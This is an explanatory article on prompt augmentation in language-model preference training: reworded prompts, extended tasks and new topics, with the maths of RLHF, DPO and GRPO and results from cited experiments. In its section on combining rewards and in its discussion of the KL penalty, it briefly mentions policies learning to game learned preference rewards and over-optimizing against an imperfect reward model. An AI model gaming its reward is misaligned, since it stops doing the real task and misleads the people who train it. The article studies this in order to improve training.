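# Prompt augmentation in preference training: reworded prompts, extended tasks and new topics

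## What is prompt augmentation in preference training?

Prompt augmentation in preference training means adding new prompts, derived from or imitating the existing ones, to the set a developer uses to train a language model to give the responses people prefer. A prompt is the text a model receives, including any instructions and formatting around the question. Preference training comes late in a chatbot's development, when the model can already continue almost any text and has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then shifts the model towards the answers that people rate above the alternatives.

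Preference training uses a finite list of prompts, often tens of thousands, and users will later write prompts that are not on it. A model can also pick up habits tied to the particular prompts it was trained on. Developers therefore expand the list by rewording prompts, extending the tasks in them, or adding prompts on new topics.

"Prompt augmentation" also refers to adding examples or detail to a prompt at the time of use, which leaves the model unchanged. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting methods, uses the term for putting a few answered questions, about the capitals of Britain and Japan for example, before a question about the capital of China.

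### From prompts to a trained policy

Given a prompt $x$, a language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The model is called a policy when it is viewed this way, as a rule for responding.

OpenAI's InstructGPT illustrates the whole path from prompts to a trained policy. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors and built three sets of prompts, mostly from what customers had typed into its test interface. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. For 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, and each comparison is a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt with a label for the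 better one. The third set had 31,000 prompts without human labels.

The preference pairs go into a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own. People disagree about which response is better (InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats a label as a matter of probability:

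$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If $y_w$ scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the probability of the recorded labels. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

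Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly expanded notation is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ r_\phi(x,y) \big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

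Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

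Prompt augmentation in RLHF changes the prompt dataset, $\mathcal{D}$. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into a base model, a reward function and a prompt dataset. The dataset matters as much as the other two because the reward function scores only the responses that the policy gives to prompts in the dataset.

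The objective leaves open how to turn scores into updates. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a further network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, obtains their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

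where std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt has no reward signal to offer. That is one reason why a new prompt may be worthless in training even though it is perfectly sensible. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, discard prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves.

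Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in reward. In a group of 16, a single successful response receives an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of a point. Chang and colleagues dropped the division in the stage that trained their model to search the web, where the rewards were noisy.

### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

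$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's on the same prompt, so it cancels. What is left is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. Let $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be the score that the policy's own probabilities imply for a response. The loss puts this score where the reward model's score stood in the Bradley–Terry formula:

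$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ contains the stored prompts and their labelled pairs, and the other symbols are as before. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, with larger steps when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

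### Where a new prompt can enter

A developer can add a new prompt to the reward model's training data, to the DPO pairs, or to the prompts for reinforcement learning. The reward model and DPO losses are both computed over complete triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, so a prompt can't be used in either until it has two responses and a preference label. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompt $x$, because the policy generates the response and the reward model scores it.

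*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) compares three options. DPO trains on the stored preference pairs. The basic form of training with a reward model keeps the prompts from the preference data but replaces the stored responses with newly sampled ones. An extended form adds prompts that nobody has annotated, which are easy to obtain, since one public collection holds a million prompts from real users. Reinforcement learning can also work with only the prompts from a preference dataset. In Amazon's recipe, Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs, and trained on those alone, using a ready-made reward model to score the policy's new answers. It is a separate question whether a reward model is reliable on prompts far from its own training data.

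DPO can still use new prompts if someone makes response pairs for them, and the preference labels need not come from a person. *Tulu 3* (2024), another open training recipe, generated responses and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge them. It used DPO for most of its preference experiments partly because DPO needed less compute. In its comparison, PPO against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and had a slightly higher average score. Prompts without response pairs are the easiest to collect, but training on them with PPO takes more compute.

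### Preferences and checkable answers

The reward in the RLHF objective does not have to come from a reward model. *Tulu 3* keeps the objective and puts an automatic check in the reward model's place:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a verifiable reward, with the constant $\alpha$ set to 10 in that work. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final number with a known answer. For an instruction such as a length limit, a short program checks the text. These prompts don't need preference labels, but each needs a reference answer or a checking program.

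*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as strong on tasks with deterministic outcomes and human feedback as the option for more subjective tasks. Its method combines the two by ranking responses first by correctness and then by the score of a preference-based model. Amazon's recipe keeps them in separate stages, with mathematics and code early and the learned preference reward last. The preference reward comes last because it is the easiest for a policy to learn to game, and a late start gives the policy less time to do so. GRPO works with either kind of reward. It is best known for its use in mathematics, but Chang and colleagues also used it in their preference stage.

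Many experiments on added prompts use verifiable rewards because correctness is easy to count. Their results may not carry over to preference training. A checker that has the right answer grades a new arithmetic problem as reliably as an old one, but a reward model may be less reliable on a new kind of request.

### Three ways to change a prompt

Suppose the original set contains the prompt "Summarise this email for my manager", followed by the email.

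A paraphrase changes a prompt's wording or format without changing which responses are good. For example, a request to summarize an email could become "Please condense the email below so that I can send it to my manager," and a good summary for the original would still be good for this one. Rewording can also apply to the fixed text that surrounds every question in a dataset. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prompt augmentation" and varies the instructions around a fixed set of 8,500 mathematics problems during training with verifiable rewards. Some of its templates also require a particular layout, such as a tagged passage in which the model checks its work, so the distinction between rewording a task and adding to it is not perfectly sharp.

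Task expansion changes what the prompt asks for by adding constraints, raising the difficulty or combining problems. The email request might become "Summarise this email for my manager in no more than 50 words, and list the deadlines it mentions." A 120-word summary that won its comparison under the original prompt now breaks the word limit, so its old label can't simply be carried over. The expanded prompt also mixes the two kinds of reward, because a program can check the word count but someone has to judge whether the summary would be useful to a manager. *Tulu 3* expanded tasks by attaching checkable constraints to ordinary instructions, and these prompts made up half of the roughly 30,000 in its verifiable set.

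A new-topic prompt covers a subject or kind of task that the original set lacks, such as "Summarise this laboratory result for the patient." It still asks for a summary, but the source is now a table of measurements, the reader is probably worried and has no medical training, and a wrong emphasis can do harm. Whether a prompt counts as new depends on the set it joins. In a hospital's training data, the laboratory result would be routine and the email to a manager might be new.

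### What it means to generalise

Developers who report that a model trained on more varied prompts "generalises better" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Robustness to wording means that the quality of a model's responses stays steady when only the phrasing of the request changes. To test it, one gives the model several paraphrases of one request that were not in its training data and measures how much the quality of the responses varies. The test measures only consistency, so a model that responds equally badly to every paraphrase can pass.

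Ability on harder tasks means succeeding when the prompt is more demanding than the training prompts were. For the email, the test might combine a 30-word limit with sorting the deadlines by date. Chang and colleagues measure something close to this with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 kinds of checkable constraint chosen to differ from those used in training. A model might do well on IFBench and still do poorly when a user words a familiar request unusually.

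The broadest claim is that training transfers to new subjects. Testing it requires prompts from fields absent from the training set, such as a prompt about a laboratory result for a model trained on office correspondence. Prompts that are merely unseen are not enough. For example, InstructGPT's main evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. This guards against memorised prompts, but the prompts still came from the same interface and the same general population of users.

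The kind of augmentation also doesn't determine which of these abilities improves. Rewording prompts might raise accuracy on the original task without making the model more consistent across phrasings, and adding a new topic might teach a habit that also helps with long lists of constraints. Lu and colleagues added prompts that differed mostly in wording, but they reported accuracy on mathematics benchmarks under a single default template, so their main result concerns skill at mathematics.

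## Why can a model overfit a fixed set of prompts?

A model overfits its training prompts when further training improves its responses to those prompts but not to others of the same kind. This can happen by chance, because the training set is a small sample of what users write and a model can do better on that sample than on other prompts. Another cause is repetition within the prompts. If every training prompt contains the same instruction, a model that learns to follow it earns the same reward as one that learns to respond that way regardless of the instruction. The difference appears only when a user changes the instruction.

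### Three sources of error

Training aims at a high average reward over every prompt that users might write, but a developer can only approximate that average. Li, Xu and Yu divide the resulting shortfall into three errors:

- The reward error, $\varepsilon_r$, is the largest difference between the learned reward $\hat r(x,y)$ and the true reward $r(x,y)$.
- The prompt-sampling error, $\varepsilon_s$, arises because a finite list of prompts represents everything users might ask.
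- The response-sampling error, $\varepsilon_a$, arises when a finite list of responses represents everything the policy might answer.

The subscripts $s$ and $a$ come from "state" and "action", the usual terms in reinforcement learning. Here the state is the prompt and the action is the response.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ over all prompts, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest $J$. Proposition 1 of the paper covers rewards between 0 and 1 and training without a Kullback–Leibler penalty ($\beta = 0$):

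$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{fresh}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{stored}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

The policy $\hat\pi_{\text{fresh}}$ is trained with a reward model on new responses the policy generates, while $\hat\pi_{\text{stored}}$ is trained only on the responses in the preference data, as in DPO.

The proof starts with the average true reward of the best policy, $\pi^*$, over all prompts and makes one substitution at a time. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes this average by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and replacing all prompts with the training prompts changes it by at most $\varepsilon_s$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained policy can't lower the average, because the trained policy is by definition the one with the highest learned reward on the training prompts. Returning to all prompts changes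 the average by at most another $\varepsilon_s$, and returning to the true reward changes it by at most another $\varepsilon_r$. The trained policy's average true reward is therefore at most $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$ below that of $\pi^*$. A policy trained on stored responses is the best one only according to an estimate based on those responses, so the proof needs two more substitutions, one into that estimate and one out of it, each of which changes the average by at most $\varepsilon_a$.

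Better preference labels reduce the reward error. Generating more responses reduces the response-sampling error and needs no new labels. More prompts reduce the prompt-sampling error, and they don't need labels either if a reward model is already in place. But they don't correct the reward model, which may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes a similar distinction between DPO's tendency to overfit its stored dataset, which lowers its performance on test data, and optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model.

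Li, Xu and Yu call their analysis "quite basic", and the proposition is more useful for identifying the errors than for calculating them. Its definition of $\varepsilon_s$ takes the worst case over every possible policy and every possible reward between 0 and 1. One such reward is 0 on each training prompt and 1 on all other prompts. If exact prompts rarely recur, the training average for that reward is wrong by almost 1, however long the list of prompts. Calculating a useful number requires some limit on how erratic the policy and the reward can be.

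The bounds don't prove that DPO is worse, because they are upper limits and the method with the higher limit may still produce the better policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one small example in which RLHF reaches a higher true reward than DPO, and another in which DPO does better. The example that favours DPO restricts the policies that the model can represent.

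### Experiments on synthetic tasks

Li, Xu and Yu measured how much each kind of extra data helps by running experiments on contextual bandits, which are tasks where a learner sees a situation, makes a single choice and receives a reward for it. The situation corresponds to the prompt, and the choice to the response. Because they wrote the reward function, they could measure how far each trained policy fell short of the best one.

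In the linear task, a prompt is a number between 0 and 1, and there are four possible responses. Each method received 20 preference pairs, and the version with new prompts also received 200 unlabelled prompts. In one run, the policy and the reward model used the same numerical features to describe prompts and responses. In a second run, the policy used different features, so the two models could match on the preference data and differ elsewhere. In a harder task, each prompt is a list of 50 numbers, and there are ten responses and 50 preference pairs. Small neural networks learn both the reward and the policy in this task.

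The table gives the average shortfall in true reward, so lower is better. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the reward scale differs between tasks.

| Task | DPO | Reward model, old prompts | Reward model, new unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, different features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 |
| Neural | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1855–0.1967 |

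In both linear tasks, most of the improvement over DPO came from scoring more responses to the old prompts. The new prompts reduced the remaining shortfall by only about 5%, compared with about 40% in the neural task. This is probably because 20 points cover a line from 0 to 1 fairly well, while 50 points leave a 50-dimensional space almost empty. Using twice as many new prompts as preference pairs achieved most of the gain, and adding more helped little. By then the main limit was probably the reward model, which was still trained on only 50 labelled pairs.

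Plots of the policies trained with mismatched features show that DPO matched the best policy closely in the regions that the preference data covered. Outside those regions, the policies trained with a reward model tended to do better.

These tasks are synthetic and easier than language. They have only four or ten possible responses, so a computer can average over all of them exactly, whereas a language model has too many possible responses to list. The policies also started with no knowledge, while a language model has already learned a great deal before preference training. The new prompts came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiments support adding more prompts of a familiar kind but don't test prompts on new topics.

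### How far can a sample of prompts mislead?

For a single policy, one can calculate the prompt-sampling error. Suppose a developer fixes the policy in advance, draws $n$ prompts independently from everything that users write, and averages the policy's reward on them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that this average is within

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

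of the true one. For 1,000 prompts, $t$ is about 0.043. For 10,000 prompts it is about 0.014. Ten times as many prompts shrink the error by a factor of about three, because $n$ is under a square root.

Training breaks the assumption that the policy is fixed in advance, because it selects a policy for scoring well on these prompts. Suppose the developer uses the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of a million candidate policies. For the guarantee to hold for all the candidates at once, the 2 in the formula has to become 2,000,000, which raises the error from 0.043 to about 0.094. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. But the calculation still shows why a score on training prompts is weaker evidence than the same score on held-out prompts.

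Now suppose the 10,000 prompts are ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 originals. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, and these are not independent, because a policy that omits the deadlines from its summary for one version of the email request will probably omit them for the other nine. The safe calculation averages the reward within each group of ten and counts the group as one draw. This gives 1,000 independent draws, so the error is again 0.043.

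That calculation is slightly pessimistic, because paraphrases do carry some new information. Survey statisticians handle similar cases, such as interviews with several people from one household, with a formula for the effective sample size. For $N$ original prompts with $k$ paraphrases each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the policy's rewards on two paraphrases of the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the 10,000 paraphrases are worth about 1,100 independent prompts. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 1,800. A low correlation means that the policy's performance depends heavily on wording, and that is the case in which paraphrases reveal the most. But no number of them can show how the policy would summarise a laboratory result if none of the 1,000 originals was about medicine.

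### Prompts that cover the relevant features

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse a policy that training has fitted to its prompts, rather than one chosen beforehand. They assume that the true reward is known, which removes the reward error, and that it is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = w^* \cdot f(x,y)$$

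The vector $f(x,y)$ lists the features and $w^*$ holds their true weights. The policy has weights $w$ of its own and gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{w \cdot f(x,y)}$. For the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$, the direction in which training moves the weights has a simple form:

$$\nabla J_S(w) = V_S(w)\,(w^* - w)$$

$J_S$ is the objective on the training prompts. The matrix $V_S$ measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If a feature never varies among those responses, its row in the matrix is zero, and training never changes its weight.

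For example, let one feature measure brevity and another measure the absence of medical jargon, with true weights of 1 and 2. The policy starts with both weights at zero and trains only on office emails. The summaries of each email vary in length, so the weight on brevity rises to 1. None of them contains medical jargon, so the weight on avoiding jargon stays at zero. The policy then has to summarise a laboratory result by choosing between two summaries that are equally short and equally likely under the reference policy. One scores 1 for avoiding jargon and the other scores 0. The best policy would choose the plain summary 88% of the time, but the trained policy chooses it 50% of the time. Training on more office emails would not change this.

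The central condition in the theory, feature coverage, rules out this situation. It requires the feature vector of every prompt and response, including those absent from training, to lie almost entirely within the directions that varied during training. Any part outside those directions must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows. Under this condition, Li, Yi and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore roughly halves the bound, and the rate does not depend on the number of features. The bound's constant factor can still be large if some features vary much less than others. Their simulations with 24 and 32 features matched the predicted rate.

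The theory gives a reason to expect good performance on new prompts if the training prompts cover the features that matter, but it provides no way to check whether a real set of prompts does so. It also assumes that the features are fixed, whereas a language model's internal features can change during training. The lesson for prompt augmentation is that a prompt's value depends on which features vary among the responses to it, so a thousand near-copies of a prompt can add less than one prompt whose responses vary in a new feature.

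### Instructions that never change

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to ignore a constant part of its prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate correct answers in two games.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Each of the 3,981 training examples paired a position with the right next move, and the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts used other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. In General Points, the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in all 10,000 training prompts and as 5 or 7 in the test prompts.

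Success under the new instructions typically rose briefly early in training and then collapsed. The models were also better at using the new move names or card values at the start than later, so they seem to have lost an ability they once had. Lin and colleagues suggest that with a "frozen" prompt, a model learns to map the changing part, such as the position on the board, directly to an answer and to ignore the fixed part.

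They tested the idea with a deliberately inconsistent game. The prompt told the model to use the new names, but the game accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by ignoring its instructions. Then they trained new models on varied instructions. In Sokoban, each training example assigned random words to the four moves and stated what each word meant. In General Points, the values of the face cards varied, and the prompt stated them.

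| Game and model | Training instructions | Original instructions | New instructions | New instructions, old rules | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19–64% |
| Sokoban, Qwen | Varied | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 9–53% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92% | 0% | 90% | 8–53% |
| Sokoban, Llama | Varied | 91% | 85–91% | 0% | 12–47% |
| General Points, Qwen | Fixed | 61% | 23–25% | 1% | 0–2% |
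| General Points, Qwen | Varied | 78% | 70–71% | 0% | 1–3% |
| General Points, Llama | Fixed | 71% | 0% | 68% | 1–2% |
| General Points, Llama | Varied | 82% | 64–72% | 0% | 0–4% |

In three of the four cases, the model trained on fixed instructions did almost as well in the inconsistent game as in the original one, so it was still playing by the old rules. The exception was Qwen on General Points, which kept some ability to use new card values and almost always failed the inconsistent game. Varied instructions brought large gains in all four cases. Lin and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to report by its average score on these tests, excluding the inconsistent game. This selection somewhat inflates the reported scores, but it can hardly explain a rise from 0% to about 90%.

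The last column shows that a model can stop overfitting its instructions without getting better at the underlying task. Varied instructions did little to improve results with larger grids, extra boxes, higher card values or a fifth card, and in Sokoban they usually made the results slightly worse. Demonstrations with written-out reasoning helped more. When these demonstrations also had varied instructions, Qwen solved 40% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles, compared with 19% after training on answers alone with fixed instructions.

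Changing the names of the moves in the Sokoban prompts also changes the correct answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would be wrong, whereas it could ignore the wording of a paraphrase and still be right. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for varying instructions in ways that change the correct answer than for rewording alone.

Preference training may produce the same habit, because the reward is the same whether a model reads or ignores an instruction that never changes. In the same paper, Qwen was also trained using GRPO with verifiable rewards, after a short supervised warm-up on written-out reasoning. It then solved 90% of the original Sokoban puzzles and between 55% and 76% of those with renamed moves, so the drop was still there but much smaller. Some of that robustness probably comes from the written-out reasoning, because supervised training on such reasoning,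 with the move names fixed, led to scores between 22% and 80% on the renamed puzzles. Related work on mathematics looks for the habit in the training updates, which can be specific to one prompt template.

### Early evidence on RLHF outside its training distribution

Until 2023, researchers almost always tested RLHF-trained models on the same kind of prompts used in training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic comparisons between performance on those prompts and performance on other kinds. They used LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and had GPT-4 instead of human judges compare its responses with reference answers.

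The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts, with about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and were then tested on summarising news articles as well. The tests for general instructions started with newly generated prompts of the same type as the training set, then used prompts from other public collections, and finally used requests with several steps that build on one another.

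Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF performed better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and that its advantage tended to grow as the test prompts differed more from the training set. A model trained on a fixed set of prompts can therefore generalize beyond those prompts. But the study compared training methods and did not vary the number or diversity of prompts, so it doesn't show how much better RLHF would have done with a wider set.

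They also found that RLHF had the drawback of making responses less varied. In a sample of 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, the RLHF models' responses to a given prompt were much more alike than the supervised models'. On some measures, even responses to different prompts were more alike. This similarity across prompts is a sign of habits that persist whatever the request, and a model can have such habits and still win most of its comparisons.

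### Repeated passes over the same prompts

Developers often train on the same prompts many times, and the model can stop improving well before training ends. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass.

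For the first five passes, success on the training problems and on held-out problems rose together. After that, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while success on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. The model was getting more reliable on problems it had already seen, but not better at mathematics in general. Over the whole run, the share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so more and more of the training went to problems the model could learn little from.

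Accuracy on held-out problems did not fall, so the damage is invisible to anyone who looks only at that figure. It appears when the model has many attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as Pass@$k$, is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On two harder benchmarks, the average single-attempt score barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had lost the ability to solve some problems it had occasionally solved before.

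The formula helps explain why. At a success rate of one in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in a thousand trillion, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its Pass@256. The training can still change how the model solves the problem. It reinforces the model's most common correct solution most often, so that solution becomes more common and rarer approaches become less likely, including some the model may need for other problems.

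This does not necessarily contradict the theory of Li, Yi and colleagues, in which more training steps tighten the bound on new prompts. Their objective includes the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which Chen and colleagues set to zero. The theory also concerns average reward, which levelled off in the experiment rather than fell.

Stopping early recovers some of the loss but lowers the single-attempt score. Chen and colleagues compared 5 passes with 20, using a variant of the method that puts more weight on discouraging wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the shorter run had a higher Pass@256 (77.4% against 73.7%) but a lower single-attempt score (36.3% against 38.5%). When repetition stops helping therefore depends on the method and on what the developer measures. It is also a poor guide to the minimum number of prompts, since this kind of training can produce gains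 even from a single example.

In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 on the harder benchmarks then rose above the untrained model's, whereas training on problems the model solved more often tended to lower Pass@256. This suggests that new prompts would be most useful where the model still fails, although the experiment only selected among existing problems. It also used one collection of problems, models of about 7 billion parameters, and verifiable rewards rather than a reward model.

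## Can the reward be trusted on prompts it was not trained on?

A new prompt can teach a policy something useful only if its training signal is correct. Adding prompts does not reduce the reward error in Li, Xu and Yu's bound, and that error does more harm if the reward model is inaccurate on the new prompts. The size of the risk depends on where the signal comes from.

### How a new prompt gets its signal

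A developer can copy the preference label from the original prompt, score new responses with a reward model, ask another language model to judge them, or run an automatic check.

Copying is the cheapest option. Suppose annotators compared a 120-word summary of the email to the manager with a 45-word one and preferred the longer. If $r^*$ is the true reward, their label is still right for a new prompt $x'$ only when

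$$r^*(x', y_w) > r^*(x', y_l)$$

The paraphrase "Please condense the email below so that I can send it to my manager" barely changes how well either response fits the prompt, so the pair can usually keep its preference label. Pairs of almost equally good responses are an exception, because even the word "condense" suggests brevity and might change which response is better.

Adding a 50-word limit to a prompt can reverse the preference between two summaries. Suppose the longer summary was originally better by 0.5 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means that 62% of annotators would choose it. If breaking the limit lowers its score by 2 points, it is now worse by 1.5 points, and only 18% would choose it. Copying the old label to the new prompt would teach a policy trained on both versions that the limit makes no difference, because the same summary would win in both.

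A program can settle that case by counting words. It can't choose between an 80-word summary and a 120-word one, because both break the limit. The developer needs new responses for that comparison. A reward model or a judge still has to rate how useful the summary is.

The laboratory result has no old pair to reuse, so the policy has to write new summaries and a person or a model has to rate them. A program could confirm that the numbers in a summary match the source, but not that a worried patient would understand them. A reward model trained only on office correspondence would still score every summary, but the score would not show whether it was reliable. A model judge needs no preference data about medicine, but it has its own biases, which are a particular concern when it judges its own answers.

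### Matched prompts and larger reward models

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on how prompts and reward models work together, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, using PPO with one of four reward models. The reward models had either 13 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained on preference pairs either from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of about 61,000 pairs, or from a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, including one on mathematics.

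The test was GSM, a set of school-level math word problems. The training prompts were either GSM's own training problems, math prompts from various datasets, or 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback. GSM problems have checkable answers, but the policy learned only from the reward model's scores, so this was preference training.

Before PPO, the policy solved 46% of the test problems. Adding GSM's training problems brought large gains with either 70B reward model, and the best run reached 62%. That run prepared the policy for a known test, since the training and test problems came from the same collection. With the 13B reward model that had seen only UltraFeedback, the policy did worse after training on either set of mathematics prompts than after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model generalized poorly to prompts unlike its training data.

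Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the policy across 11 benchmarks. They pooled UltraFeedback's prompts with 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts, then drew 60,908 from the pool, as many as UltraFeedback contains. The table compares the two sets and gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

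| Reward model and its data | RewardBench | GSM, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM, mixed prompts | Overall, UltraFeedback prompts | Overall, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0% | 54.5% | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5% | 52.0% | 61.8 | 61.1 |

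The mixed prompts slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models, while GSM scores rose in some cases and fell in others. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback already contained plenty of mathematics and code, so the extra prompts mostly displaced other subjects. But adding the new prompts to the full UltraFeedback set brought no further improvement either. Displacement is also a weaker explanation for the much larger losses when the starting model was Llama 3 8B. There, the mixed prompts lowered the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

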